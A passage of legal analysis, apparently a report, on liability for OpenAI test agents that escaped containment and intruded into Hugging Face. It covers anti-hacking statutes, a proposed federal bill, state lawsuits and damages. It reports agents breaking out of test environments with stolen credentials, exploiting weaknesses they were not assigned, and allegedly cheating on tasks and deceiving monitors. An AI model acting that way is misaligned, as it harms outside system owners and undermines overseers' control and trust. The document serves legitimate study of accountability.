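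Strict liability might even encourage some research into dangers, because it weakens the incentive that negligence law gives companies not to look for them. A company owes compensation whether or not it knew of a fault, and it can save money by finding the fault before it causes harm. Knowledge would still matter for punitive damages, which courts can add to punish especially bad conduct.

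## Computer-intrusion law and the question of intent

Hugging Face could also sue under anti-hacking laws, which don't require a defective product or a broken machine. According to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI's autonomous AI intrusion into Hugging Face*, OpenAI's own account describes acts that would probably breach the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) if a person had committed them. But the Act is aimed at people who intend to break in, and nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target.

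### What the two statutes require

Congress passed the first version of the CFAA in 1984 to protect government computers and those that held financial or national security data. Since 1996, it has covered almost any computer connected to the internet. The Act creates criminal offenses and also lets victims sue the offender. Section 502 of California's Penal Code, which dates from 1987, does the same under state law.

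In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (2026), Judge Milan Smith discusses the most relevant provision of each statute. The table applies these provisions to the July attack.

| Element | CFAA, section 1030(a)(2) | Penal Code, section 502(c)(7) | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A person or company "accesses" a computer and obtains information | A person or company "accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer | Agents entered live servers and took data, but OpenAI could deny that it was the one gaining access |
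| Lack of permission | "without authorization", or beyond what the authorisation allows | "without permission" | Almost certain |
| State of mind | "intentionally" | "knowingly" | Disputed |
| Loss, for a civil claim | At least $5,000 within a year | Damage or loss to the owner or lessee | Very likely |

Lack of permission is the easiest element to prove. The Supreme Court held in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) that people exceed their authorisation if they enter files that are off limits to them, but not if they use permitted files for an improper purpose, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. The agents used stolen credentials to enter systems that were closed to them, so this distinction doesn't help OpenAI. Other incidents are less clear. A federal appeals court has held that collecting data from public web pages is not access without authorisation, so the OpenAI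 agent that queried a public chatbot in September may not have breached the CFAA.

The rules on loss also favour Hugging Face. The CFAA counts the reasonable cost of responding to an intrusion and restoring systems as loss, whereas a court hearing a negligence case might reject that cost as purely economic loss. Section 502 covers the expense of checking whether an intruder altered anything, but only the owner or lessee of the computer or data can sue under it. That could be a problem for LASST, whose suit relies on this section.

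The CFAA bars civil claims for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software, an exception OpenAI could use in its defense. Hugging Face would then have to base its claim on the intrusion itself, not on how carelessly OpenAI built the model.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The first appeals court to consider an AI agent under the CFAA had to decide who was accessing the computer. Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, includes an optional agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon for a user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step.

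Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products could not enter Amazon's store. Amazon sued in November 2025. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the trial judge granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026, finding that Perplexity probably needed Amazon's permission as well as the user's. On 4 August, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the injunction and sent the case back.

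Smith, who wrote the opinion, reasoned that the CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or a company. The Assistant is only a tool, so the court asked whether Perplexity had used it to enter Amazon's computers, and concluded that the users had done so instead. Their browsers communicated with Amazon, while Perplexity's servers exchanged screenshots and instructions with the users' computers and never contacted Amazon directly. The section 502 claim failed for the same reason, even though that statute may define access more broadly.

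Amazon had relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same court held a company liable for continuing to cause promotional messages to be sent on Facebook after receiving a demand to stop. Smith answered that the court had assumed there was access in that case without discussing it. He also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. He warned that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary shoppers accomplices to a federal crime.

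OpenAI could not point to a customer in this way, because its own staff started the July exercises and no outside user had asked the agents to act. In the Medicare case, OpenAI itself asked the agent to research medical spending, so it was both the user and the developer. If an agent is a tool and its user is the one who gains access, Smith's reasoning may help a claimant against OpenAI.

OpenAI could reply that Comet's users chose to visit Amazon, whereas nobody chose Hugging Face as a target. It could argue that a tool that selects its own target has no user in the relevant sense, so no person accessed the 41 servers. A court might hesitate to accept that, but the rule of lenity would support OpenAI if the statute is truly ambiguous.

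Smith confined the ruling to the evidence in that case. He did not decide whether a developer might control an agent closely enough to access a computer through it, or whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for what the Assistant does.

### Whether OpenAI "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face

Even if a court treats the agents' access as OpenAI's, the claimant must still prove that the company had the required state of mind. The CFAA is the stricter of the two statutes on intent. In 1986, Congress replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in this part of the Act so that it would not cover people who accessed someone else's files by accident.

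Section 502 still requires only knowledge, and its phrase "causes to be accessed" makes it easier to connect a company to its agent. But the company must know what it is causing, which under California's Penal Code means being aware of the relevant facts, whether or not it realises the act is illegal. OpenAI knew it was running agents that could hack, but on the published evidence, nobody there knew during the attack that the agents were inside Hugging Face. Read literally, neither statute therefore covers the July attack.

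A claimant could argue for a broader reading based on what OpenAI knew about its models' behavior. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, by the blogger seldo, cites an 11 May paper on ExploitGym that OpenAI staff co-wrote. The paper reported that GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, of which only 120 counted because the model obtained the other 90 through weaknesses it was not assigned to exploit. OpenAI therefore had reason to expect its models to depart from an exercise. The result is weaker evidence that OpenAI expected them to attack another company, which is a much larger departure.

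The number of runs complicates the argument. Suppose that each of 10,000 independent test runs has a one-in-a-thousand chance of intruding on an outsider. The probability of at least one intrusion is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. A developer that knew these figures would be almost certain that an intrusion would happen, but wouldn't know which run would cause it or who the victim would be. Criminal law doesn't ordinarily treat such statistical certainty as intent. A construction company may know that accidents are almost inevitable across hundreds of building sites, but that doesn't mean it intends to injure anyone.

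A company also cannot protect itself by deliberately refusing to look. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the US Supreme Court said that a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes a fact is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. Courts can treat wilful blindness as knowledge. OpenAI left some test runs without its usual monitors, but a claimant would need evidence that staff suspected intrusions and chose not to find out. Carelessness or a wish to save computing power would not be enough.

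### Recklessness in running the test

Recklessness fits the facts better. A person is reckless if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, even if they hope nothing will happen. OpenAI tested without some safeguards after earlier agents had escaped, though it could argue that it had since repaired the package service and thought the environment was secure.

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) argues that this kind of conduct could expose a developer to criminal and civil liability under another part of the CFAA, section 1030(a)(5)(B). It covers someone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional, so the provision doesn't solve the main problem.

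The cases that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limitation. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeals court upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, a graduate student whose self-copying program, or worm, had spread through university and military computers and crashed many of them. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), car owners sued over a remote software update that had unintentionally caused damage, and the court allowed the claim to proceed. Neither defendant had to intend the damage, but both intended their software to enter other people's machines.

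In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) asks how OpenAI's case differs from the Morris worm, since both were experiments that escaped the lab. Morris released the worm onto the network himself, whereas OpenAI meant its agents to break into practice targets in a closed environment. *Morris* would be a much better precedent for a case in which a developer deliberately gave a hacking agent access to outside systems and only the damage was unexpected.

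### Failing to stop an intrusion

A developer that sees its agent inside a stranger's computer and lets it continue has a weaker excuse, because it now knows what it is causing and a jury could infer that it intends the access to go on. *Power Ventures* gives some support by analogy, since the company in that case lost its excuse when it kept accessing Facebook after Facebook demanded that it stop.

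In most of the 2026 incidents, however, the developer learned of the intrusion too late for that knowledge to make it intentional. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face and Medicare intrusions to its agents only after the intrusions had ended. The June alert concerned only OpenAI's own network.

The September incident comes closer, because OpenAI allegedly let the run continue for two hours after detecting it. But the agent had queried a public chatbot, and a claimant would have a much stronger case if the same delay had involved a target like Hugging Face. As real-time monitoring improves, developers will have more chances to stop an intrusion and will find it harder to claim they did not know about it.

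### Why a prosecution is unlikely to succeed

Ryan Calo told AFP that he did not think a criminal case was likely to succeed. He said a company would have to be at least reckless, by which he meant "substantially certain the crime would occur" and building or prompting the system anyway. OpenAI had seen its agents escape before July, but that did not make an attack on another company substantially certain.

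Calo's explanation is stricter than the usual definition of recklessness because it requires substantial certainty, which lawyers more often use to define knowledge. A prosecutor might be able to prove that OpenAI was reckless in the usual sense, but that wouldn't be enough for the relevant CFAA offences, which don't accept recklessness about the access itself.

Former prosecutors disagree about how far existing law could apply. In the Los Angeles Times article *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, says it would be "a pretty big stretch" to claim that the companies intended the intrusions. He expects that even if an agent acted intentionally, its intent would be hard to attribute to its developer. Michael Zweiback, who led a federal cybercrime section in Los Angeles, thinks prosecutors have statutes they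 could use against a company that tests agents recklessly, but would have to decide whether to make an example of it.

Federal officials have shown little sign of wanting to prosecute developers for intrusions they did not intend. In June, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 directed the Attorney General to prioritise Computer Fraud and Abuse Act cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally, but an executive order can't change what prosecutors must prove. In September, FBI Director Kash Patel told a congressional hearing that the bureau should pursue people who create models with the intention of committing a crime. By every account so far, that policy would exclude OpenAI's July test, because the company did not intend a crime.

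Common Dreams' *If AI Commits a Crime, We Already Know Who to Charge* argues that prosecutors should test the question in federal court now, because the threat of prison might lead executives to adopt better controls. A prosecution would at least produce a ruling, but an acquittal on intent might leave developers less worried than they are now. Congress can change the required state of mind more directly.

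### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, a bill that would set separate standards for operators, who run agents, and developers, who build them.

According to MeriTalk, the bill would apply parts of the CFAA to an operator that knowingly runs an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. The prosecution or claimant would have to show that the operator knew it was running the agent, but not that it knew the agent would break in. However, this wording seems to make liability depend on whether the agent was reckless, which would bring back the problem of finding a state of mind in software. In a newspaper article quoted by MeriTalk, Hawley instead described users who deploy agents "in a reckless way", a standard that a court could apply by looking only at human decisions.

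A developer would be criminally and civilly liable if it failed to implement reasonable safeguards when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. OpenAI would have trouble denying that it knew, because it ran ExploitGym to measure hacking ability. A case like the July attack would therefore depend mostly on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI was also the operator in that test, so both standards could apply to it.

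Hawley describes the developer standard as reckless design, but "had reason to know" and "reasonable safeguards" describe negligence. The difference matters because the bill carries criminal penalties, and Murphy says the heads of large AI companies could face prison. A developer that honestly believed its test environment was secure might escape liability under a recklessness standard but not under a negligence standard.

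The federal Attorney General and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a CFAA hacking offence. A victim might also be able to seek compensation, since the bill makes developers civilly liable and the CFAA already allows private claims. Even if Congress passed the bill, prosecutors could not use its new offences against anyone for the July attack, because the Constitution bans retroactive criminal laws.

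### Objections to the bill

Hawley argued for the bill at a Senate subcommittee hearing on 30 September, before he and Murphy announced it. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that Hawley compared AI developers to manufacturers, who must pay when a faulty product hurts people.

Other Republicans were more worried about competition with China. Joni Ernst said the United States must continue to innovate and not fall behind, and Rick Scott made a similar point, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Hawley predicted that developers would pay more attention to how they trained their agents if they knew they would be liable. His argument suggests that the bill would improve safety, but it doesn't show that the improvement would be worth any delay.

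The bill's effect on developers would depend on what courts consider reasonable. Chris Painter, the president of METR, told the hearing that agents often do too much, too fast, for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use other AI systems to monitor them. If courts accepted such monitoring as reasonable, the bill might add little to what careful developers already spend. If developers couldn't predict what courts would accept, they might abandon useful tests to protect their executives from prosecution.

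RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026) objects that liability for a crime belongs to the people who commit it. The article compares the bill to making a car manufacturer pay when robbers use one of its cars to escape. The objection is reasonable when an outsider deliberately misuses an agent, and Patel has made much the same point about criminals who alter a lawfully made model. It doesn't fit the July attack, because nobody was deliberately misusing the agent. OpenAI had built the system and was testing it when it went beyond the limits of the test.

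Participants in the October panel that Keith reported on warned against automatically assigning criminal intent to a developer because its agent broke the law. Supporters of the bill can reply that it would punish the developer's own failure to take precautions. That answers the panel's concern, but not the objection that prison is too harsh for what might be ordinary carelessness.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, suggested a different division between criminal and civil law. He told the senators that criminal law has a place, but having to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit its use. He encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. He also said that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could already support civil cases. Strict liability would compensate more victims than the bill's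 developer standard.

Democrats on the subcommittee wanted mandatory safety standards and reviews, which could prevent an intrusion rather than assign blame afterwards. Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House accord as unenforceable because companies could choose to stop being "morally bound". The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, and according to RedState, a bill mandating such standards and reviews was unlikely to advance before the next Congress.

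## Suits by states and public-interest groups to change how models are tested

Paul Ohm told senators on 30 September that existing law could already support civil cases against AI developers. A nonprofit had filed one in California the day before. Two more followed in November, one from a coalition of campaign groups and one from the state. The claimants in all three cases want a judge to change how developers build or test their models, and none is suing over a break-in to its own computers.

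### Why others sued when Hugging Face did not

Hugging Face worked with OpenAI to resolve the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*. Clement Delangue has no plans to sue. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* quotes him as saying in July that AI safety would be solved "in the open, collaboratively".

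A lawsuit would also carry risks for Hugging Face. A court might reject its claim because its losses were purely financial, and OpenAI's lawyers would ask about the two flaws in Hugging Face's dataset processor. If Hugging Face won or settled, it would probably receive money, but OpenAI could go on testing as before.

Campaign groups and attorneys general want AI companies to change how they test models. The nonprofit LASST sued OpenAI in September. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, that he hoped a court order would give OpenAI and the rest of the industry a reason to change how they develop AI.

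### California's Unfair Competition Law

All three suits rely on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which protects the public as well as competing businesses. It bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and a claimant needs to prove only one of these.

Under the UCL, an unlawful practice is one that breaks some other law, and claimants can borrow that law even if it gives them no right to sue. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), an organisation accused a supermarket chain of selling cigarettes to children. California's Supreme Court let the group sue under the UCL even though only the state could enforce the criminal statute it cited. LASST is doing the same with section 502, the state's anti-hacking law, although it doesn't own or lease the computers or data at Hugging Face. It must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, because borrowing a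 law doesn't remove any of its requirements.

Courts disagree about what makes a practice unfair. Some weigh its harm against its usefulness, while others ask whether it offends a policy the legislature has written into law. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the company did not mean to.

In 2004, California's voters restricted who can bring these cases. A private claimant must now have lost money or property because of the practice, but the Attorney General can sue without showing any injury. Private claimants can ask for an injunction and the return of money the defendant took from them, but not for damages. Only public prosecutors can seek civil penalties. A judge decides the whole case without a jury.

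The table compares the three suits, all filed in San Francisco Superior Court.

| | LASST | Four campaign groups | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed | 29 September | 12 November | 16 November |
| Claimants | LASST, based in New York | Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI | The people of California, through Attorney General Rob Bonta |
| Defendants | OpenAI Group PBC and the OpenAI Foundation | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXSI | OpenAI Group PBC, the OpenAI Foundation and up to 100 parties the state may name later |
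| Right to sue | Staff time diverted to the Hugging Face attack | At least one group must have lost money or property | State law, with no injury needed |
| Legal grounds | UCL | UCL | UCL and public nuisance |
| Order sought | No unauthorised access to computers, no unfair practices | No new models | Monitoring and secure test environments, plus penalties and profits |
| Defendants' reply | "Completely without merit" | Formal answers due in mid-December at the earliest | The suit "appears to single out OpenAI" |

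### LASST and the cost of responding

LASST's suit against OpenAI appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems, according to a CNBC report cited in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). LASST takes most of its facts from OpenAI's own account of the July attack. It alleges that OpenAI switched off the filters that block hacking, gave agents tasks they could not solve as intended, and supervised them poorly. It also lists incidents discovered later, including a May attack on RubyGems, as evidence that the agents will probably break out again unless a court intervenes.

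LASST argues that all this was unlawful and unfair. Under section 502, it accuses OpenAI of entering Hugging Face's systems and taking data. According to Bot Mutiny, LASST also accuses the company of introducing a "computer contaminant", the statute's term for code that alters, damages or transmits information without the owner's permission. Lotz reports that LASST alleges OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Without evidence that anyone at OpenAI knew of the access at the time, this ground probably depends on wilful blindness.

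The unfairness ground looks more promising, because LASST can argue it without proving what anyone knew. It accuses OpenAI of making other people pay for its unsafe decisions, citing a letter in which OpenAI and other technology leaders urged organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. The advice was sensible, but LASST objects that a company whose agents attack strangers should not leave those strangers to pay for the defences.

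OpenAI will probably first challenge LASST's right to sue, which depends on the dozens of hours its staff diverted to briefing officials and the public. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar injury in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), where the association's staff had spent more than 200 hours helping doctors respond to an insurer's restrictions on referrals. The court held that such time counts as a loss of money or property if the organisation has a genuine existing mission, the practice threatens that mission, and the time was not spent preparing the lawsuit.

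LASST's position is weaker than the doctors' association's in two respects. The association had members working under the insurer's policy, whereas LASST had no dealings with Hugging Face or the test. OpenAI can also argue that the dozens of hours LASST spent were part of its ordinary work, because an organisation founded to promote safe technology might otherwise have spent them briefing officials about some other danger. LASST can answer that the court asked for a threat to an organisation's mission and did not require it to have members. If a judge accepts that answer, almost any advocacy group could sue over an incident in its field by spending staff time on it. A judge who dislikes that result may look for a way to distinguish the Aetna case.

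The choice of a state court matters because California's courts don't have to follow *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), in which the US Supreme Court held that groups cannot create a right to sue in federal court by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions.

According to Lotz, the order LASST wants would bar OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" computers without authorisation. If OpenAI did not know about the July attack, the same attack would not have breached this order. LASST also asks the court to ban unlawful or unfair business practices in general. Judges are wary of orders that only repeat a statute, because the company cannot tell from them which tests it may run. An order that named specific practices, such as running a hacking test without monitoring, would be more useful and easier to enforce.

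### Four groups against five developers

The November coalition asks for much more under the same statute. It wants a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI (SpaceX's AI business) from developing or deploying new models, according to the Associated Press' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Besides the incidents already described, the groups cite the companies' acknowledgements that their technology might someday destroy humanity. In the headline of its press release, *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026), Public Citizen also accuses the companies' systems of proliferating biological weapons.

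In their complaint, the groups say that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable. The comparison has some force, since a drug company that warned its next medicine might kill everyone could not sell it. But a regulator would stop the drug company under a statute written for that purpose, while the groups are asking a judge to do the regulator's job under a general law on business practices.

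The companies' warnings are useful evidence under the version of the unfairness test that weighs harm against usefulness, because even a small chance of such a disaster would count heavily. They are less useful for showing how likely the harm is, because a judge would want to know what the next model will probably do, and a chief executive's remark is about what AI might do someday.

The order would also cover far more than the conduct in dispute, stopping a model designed to fold proteins along with one trained to hack. The evidence is also uneven. Outside investigators have documented one OpenAI attack in detail, while Meta's known case followed a contractor's mistake. A judge would have to examine each company's conduct separately and might find grounds to restrict only some of the companies.

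Suing five of the largest developers together has the advantage that the order would bind them all at once. An order against OpenAI alone would delay it while its competitors carried on, which is one reason developers give for not slowing down by themselves. The coalition's order would not cover Alibaba or other developers abroad, however.

The groups sued days after Democrats won back control of Congress in a midterm election, and the Associated Press notes that those Democrats stress the need to regulate AI. The defendants could also argue, then, that so large a decision should be left to Congress, and a judge might agree.

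### What California says OpenAI told the public

California's complaint is also severe, but its request is narrower. Engadget reports that the state wants OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its test environments, and does not ask for a halt to AI development. California has more to lose from a halt than most states. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI.

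Much of the state's case concerns deception. California Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI told the public it ran experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight, while leaving off safeguards, breaking its own internal policies, and ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. In a passage quoted by Scripps News, Bonta says that OpenAI's models "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the monitors meant to catch them.

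This approach avoids the hardest part of LASST's case. To prove deception, California must show what OpenAI told the public and that it was misleading, but not that anyone knew the agents were inside Hugging Face or that a customer relied on the assurances. OpenAI has said that before July its monitors did not cover every run that involved tools. If it had promised constant oversight of those runs, that promise would be hard to reconcile with this statement. OpenAI could defend vaguer language, such as a claim that its safeguards were "robust", as opinion that nobody could prove false.

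The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI denies stonewalling. It told Myrow that it had briefed the Attorney General's office several times and had not found another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. Both accounts could be true, since a company can give briefings without handing over the underlying records.

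OpenAI's complaint that California has singled it out is probably a weak defence, because the state may sue one company for conduct that others share, just as police may stop one speeding driver among many. The complaint could still affect the remedy, since a judge might hesitate to impose costs on OpenAI that its competitors don't bear.

### Public nuisance and software testing

California's second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. Under the state's Civil Code, a nuisance is something that harms health, offends the senses or obstructs the free use of property. It is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time. Classic examples are a blocked highway and a factory that fouls a town's air. A public body can ask a court to abate a public nuisance, meaning stop it or clean it up.

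California's Supreme Court set out the main test for public nuisance in *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), when it allowed San José to restrict the activities of a gang that had taken over a four-block neighbourhood. The interference with the public must be substantial, and it must be unreasonable, meaning that the harm outweighs the social value of the conduct.

The result of that comparison depends on which harms and benefits the court considers. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that the state compares the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users with the social value of *unsafe* testing. Described that way, the testing has hardly any value. OpenAI would say that the court should consider the value of finding out, before customers get a model, whether it can hack. The state's description is fairer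 if the safeguards it wants would not change the test results, which is a question for expert witnesses.

The state must also show that enough people are affected. The July attack directly hit one company and a few of its users and neighbours. California responds that a future loss of control could threaten any product or service that depends on a computer or an internet connection. Courts can stop a nuisance before it causes harm, but they expect good evidence that the harm will occur.

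A related objection is that Hugging Face's servers are private property, while public nuisance protects rights that the public shares. Paint manufacturers made a similar argument when ten California cities and counties sued them over lead paint inside private homes. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a state appeals court rejected it, reasoning that housing is an essential resource for a community, like water or electricity. California could make a similar case for computer networks. The manufacturers were liable because they had promoted the paint for indoor use while knowing it was dangerous. California likewise alleges that OpenAI tested models "it knew to be dangerous", but OpenAI did not encourage anyone to let its agents in.

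Courts in other states have been more cautious. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of opioids. It held that public nuisance law was not meant for such disputes, and that judges who extended it to them would be making policy. That decision doesn't bind California's courts, and the lead-paint ruling gives Bonta a better precedent than he would have in most states. But nuisance remains the less certain of his two claims. If it failed, he could still obtain an injunction under the UCL.

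### Asking a judge to supervise research

Daniel Ho told Myrow that a judge could order OpenAI to improve its monitoring and adopt other safeguards. An order to monitor every run that involves tools would be easy to enforce, because an inspector could check the logs. It is much harder to tell whether a test environment is secure. When OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, the repair held for less than two days. Detailed technical rules in a court order might also be out of date within months.

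California courts sometimes refuse this kind of work. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a patient's representative used the UCL to sue nursing homes for having too few nurses. An appeals court upheld the dismissal because a state health agency was better equipped to decide how many nurses each home needed, and supervising an injunction would have burdened the court. OpenAI could make the same argument about its tests, but its argument would be weaker than the nursing homes' because no California agency inspects how developers contain their models. The Office of Emergency Services receives reports under SB 53 but does not approve tests.

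OpenAI might also argue that SB 53 shows how the legislature wanted to deal with dangerous models, and that a judge shouldn't add to it. But a statute protects a company from a UCL claim only if it clearly permits what the company did or bars the claim, and SB 53 does neither for a poorly contained test.

The claimants must also persuade the judge that there is still something to prevent, because an injunction deals with future conduct. OpenAI can point to its pauses, new monitors and separate barriers. California and LASST can reply that an agent escaped again in September, after the company had tightened its controls, and that a company can drop voluntary measures at any time. On present evidence, the claimants have the stronger argument.

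A settlement could solve some of the practical problems. OpenAI and the state could agree on technical rules, name an independent expert to check them, and allow for changes as methods improve. The judge could enforce the agreement. However, the public would get a less complete account of what happened.

IBTimes UK reported in mid-November that no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke California law or created a public nuisance. Coverage of the nonprofits' suits up to then reported no ruling either.

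### What the penalties could come to

California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be

80 × $2,500 × 2 = **$400,000**

Florida's Attorney General puts OpenAI's value at more than $850 billion, so this amount would be about one two-millionth of that. The amount could also be an overestimate, because a loss of control that affected nobody outside the company may not break any law.

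Courts have no fixed way of counting violations and can count incidents, victims, days or misleading messages, depending on the practice. In a case over pelvic mesh implants, California proved that Johnson & Johnson had misled doctors and patients. The trial judge counted about 275,000 violations of the UCL and a related advertising law, mostly individual communications, and imposed a penalty of $1,250 for each. An appeals court reduced the total from $344 million to $302 million in 2022.

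The table shows how much the method could matter here. The number of customers is invented.

| What the court counts as one violation | Violations per defendant | Maximum for two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each customer who received a misleading assurance about safety | 1 million | $5 billion |

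The last figure is a maximum that a court would be very unlikely to impose. Judges must consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, whether it was wilful, and what the defendant can afford. But the comparison helps explain why the state emphasizes deception so much, since a company can make the same deceptive statement to a million people but would have far fewer escaped agents.

California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct. The state would struggle to connect any profit to a research model that OpenAI never sold. It might more easily recover profits from subscriptions that customers bought after reading misleading assurances.

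For a company of this size, an injunction would probably matter more than penalties based on the number of incidents. Suppose OpenAI spends $100 million a year on computing power for tests that it does not currently monitor. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to that cost, so an order to monitor the tests would cost it about $20 million a year, 50 times the $400,000 penalty. The order would also remain in force after OpenAI had paid the penalty, and the state could return to court if the company broke it. Each day of an intentional breach can bring a further penalty of up to $6,000, and a judge can punish disobedience as contempt. Myrow adds that an order in OpenAI's home state could influence its rivals.

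### Other states and the Federal Trade Commission

By the end of September, 15 other states had written to OpenAI about the attack. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General, they demanded that it preserve records and stop the tests that led to the breach until it could show it could run them safely. The states say OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, but a letter can't compel it to stop anything. In its announcement, Pennsylvania wrote that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, when the company was testing it internally. The error could matter in court because a consumer-protection claim is easier to make about a product that consumers can use.

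Five members of that coalition sued OpenAI on 14 October, as did Arizona, Arkansas and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the eight states filed separately but share lawyers, and that their complaints contain long identical passages. The suits concern what ChatGPT tells children and vulnerable adults, so a victory might do little to change how OpenAI contains its agents.

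Florida has gone further than the rest of the coalition. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, it sued five OpenAI companies over ChatGPT under the state's unfair-practices law and for public nuisance. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) also seeks to hold Sam Altman personally liable, alleging that he directed the company's safety policies and chose which features it released. On 28 September, Attorney General James Uthmeier asked a court to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing its technology further, Lotz reports. To win such an order, a state normally has to show early on that it will probably win its case and that waiting would cause serious harm. A freeze on all development is a lot to ask for at that stage, and harm from chatbot conversations would be weak evidence for it, because a judge could restrict the chatbot instead.

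The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive practices, is investigating the whole industry. An FTC official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. Myrow says it followed the Hugging Face attack, while Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in it. Myrow warns that such investigations can take years.

The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of that ban. But it can negotiate an order, which typically lasts 20 years and often requires regular outside assessments, and seek penalties if the company breaks it. It has used such orders against technology companies that misled people about privacy and data security. Similar orders on AI testing could apply to developers across the country, including those California has not sued.

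## Damages, insurance and harms too large to pay

An order from a California judge or the FTC might change how OpenAI tests its models, but Hugging Face would probably get no money from it. To be compensated, Hugging Face would have to claim damages or reach a settlement. These can work when the loss is moderate and the developer is rich, but they don't work well for a disaster that costs more than the developer owns.

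### What a victim can recover

After an intrusion, the damages owed to a company usually cover the cost of investigating the breach, restoring systems and replacing stolen credentials, plus the profit lost while its service was down.

Lost profit is not the same as lost revenue. Suppose the hotel company in the invented case spends $300,000 rebuilding its database. It also loses $2 million in bookings, but saves $1.2 million on staff and cleaning because the rooms are empty. Its damages are

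$300,000 + ($2,000,000 − $1,200,000) = **$1.1 million**

The hotel company must also take reasonable steps to limit its loss. If a backup would have let it reopen after two weeks, it can't recover losses from the developer for a third week.

The damages a claimant can recover depend on which law it sues under. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a claimant whose only basis for suing is a loss of at least $5,000 can recover only economic damages, and lost revenue counts only if an interruption of service caused it. So Hugging Face probably couldn't recover revenue it lost because customers stopped trusting it and later left. Section 502 of California's Penal Code lets a court award the winner its legal fees, although each side in a US lawsuit normally pays its own.

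### Hugging Face's request for $100 million

Clement Delangue demanded the agents' full execution traces and $100 million worth of computing power from OpenAI, Constantin (2026) reported in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*. He wanted developers and researchers to use the computing power to build new security tools, as Jacobs explains in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. The headline of *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026) shortens the demands to $100 million, though he did not ask for cash.

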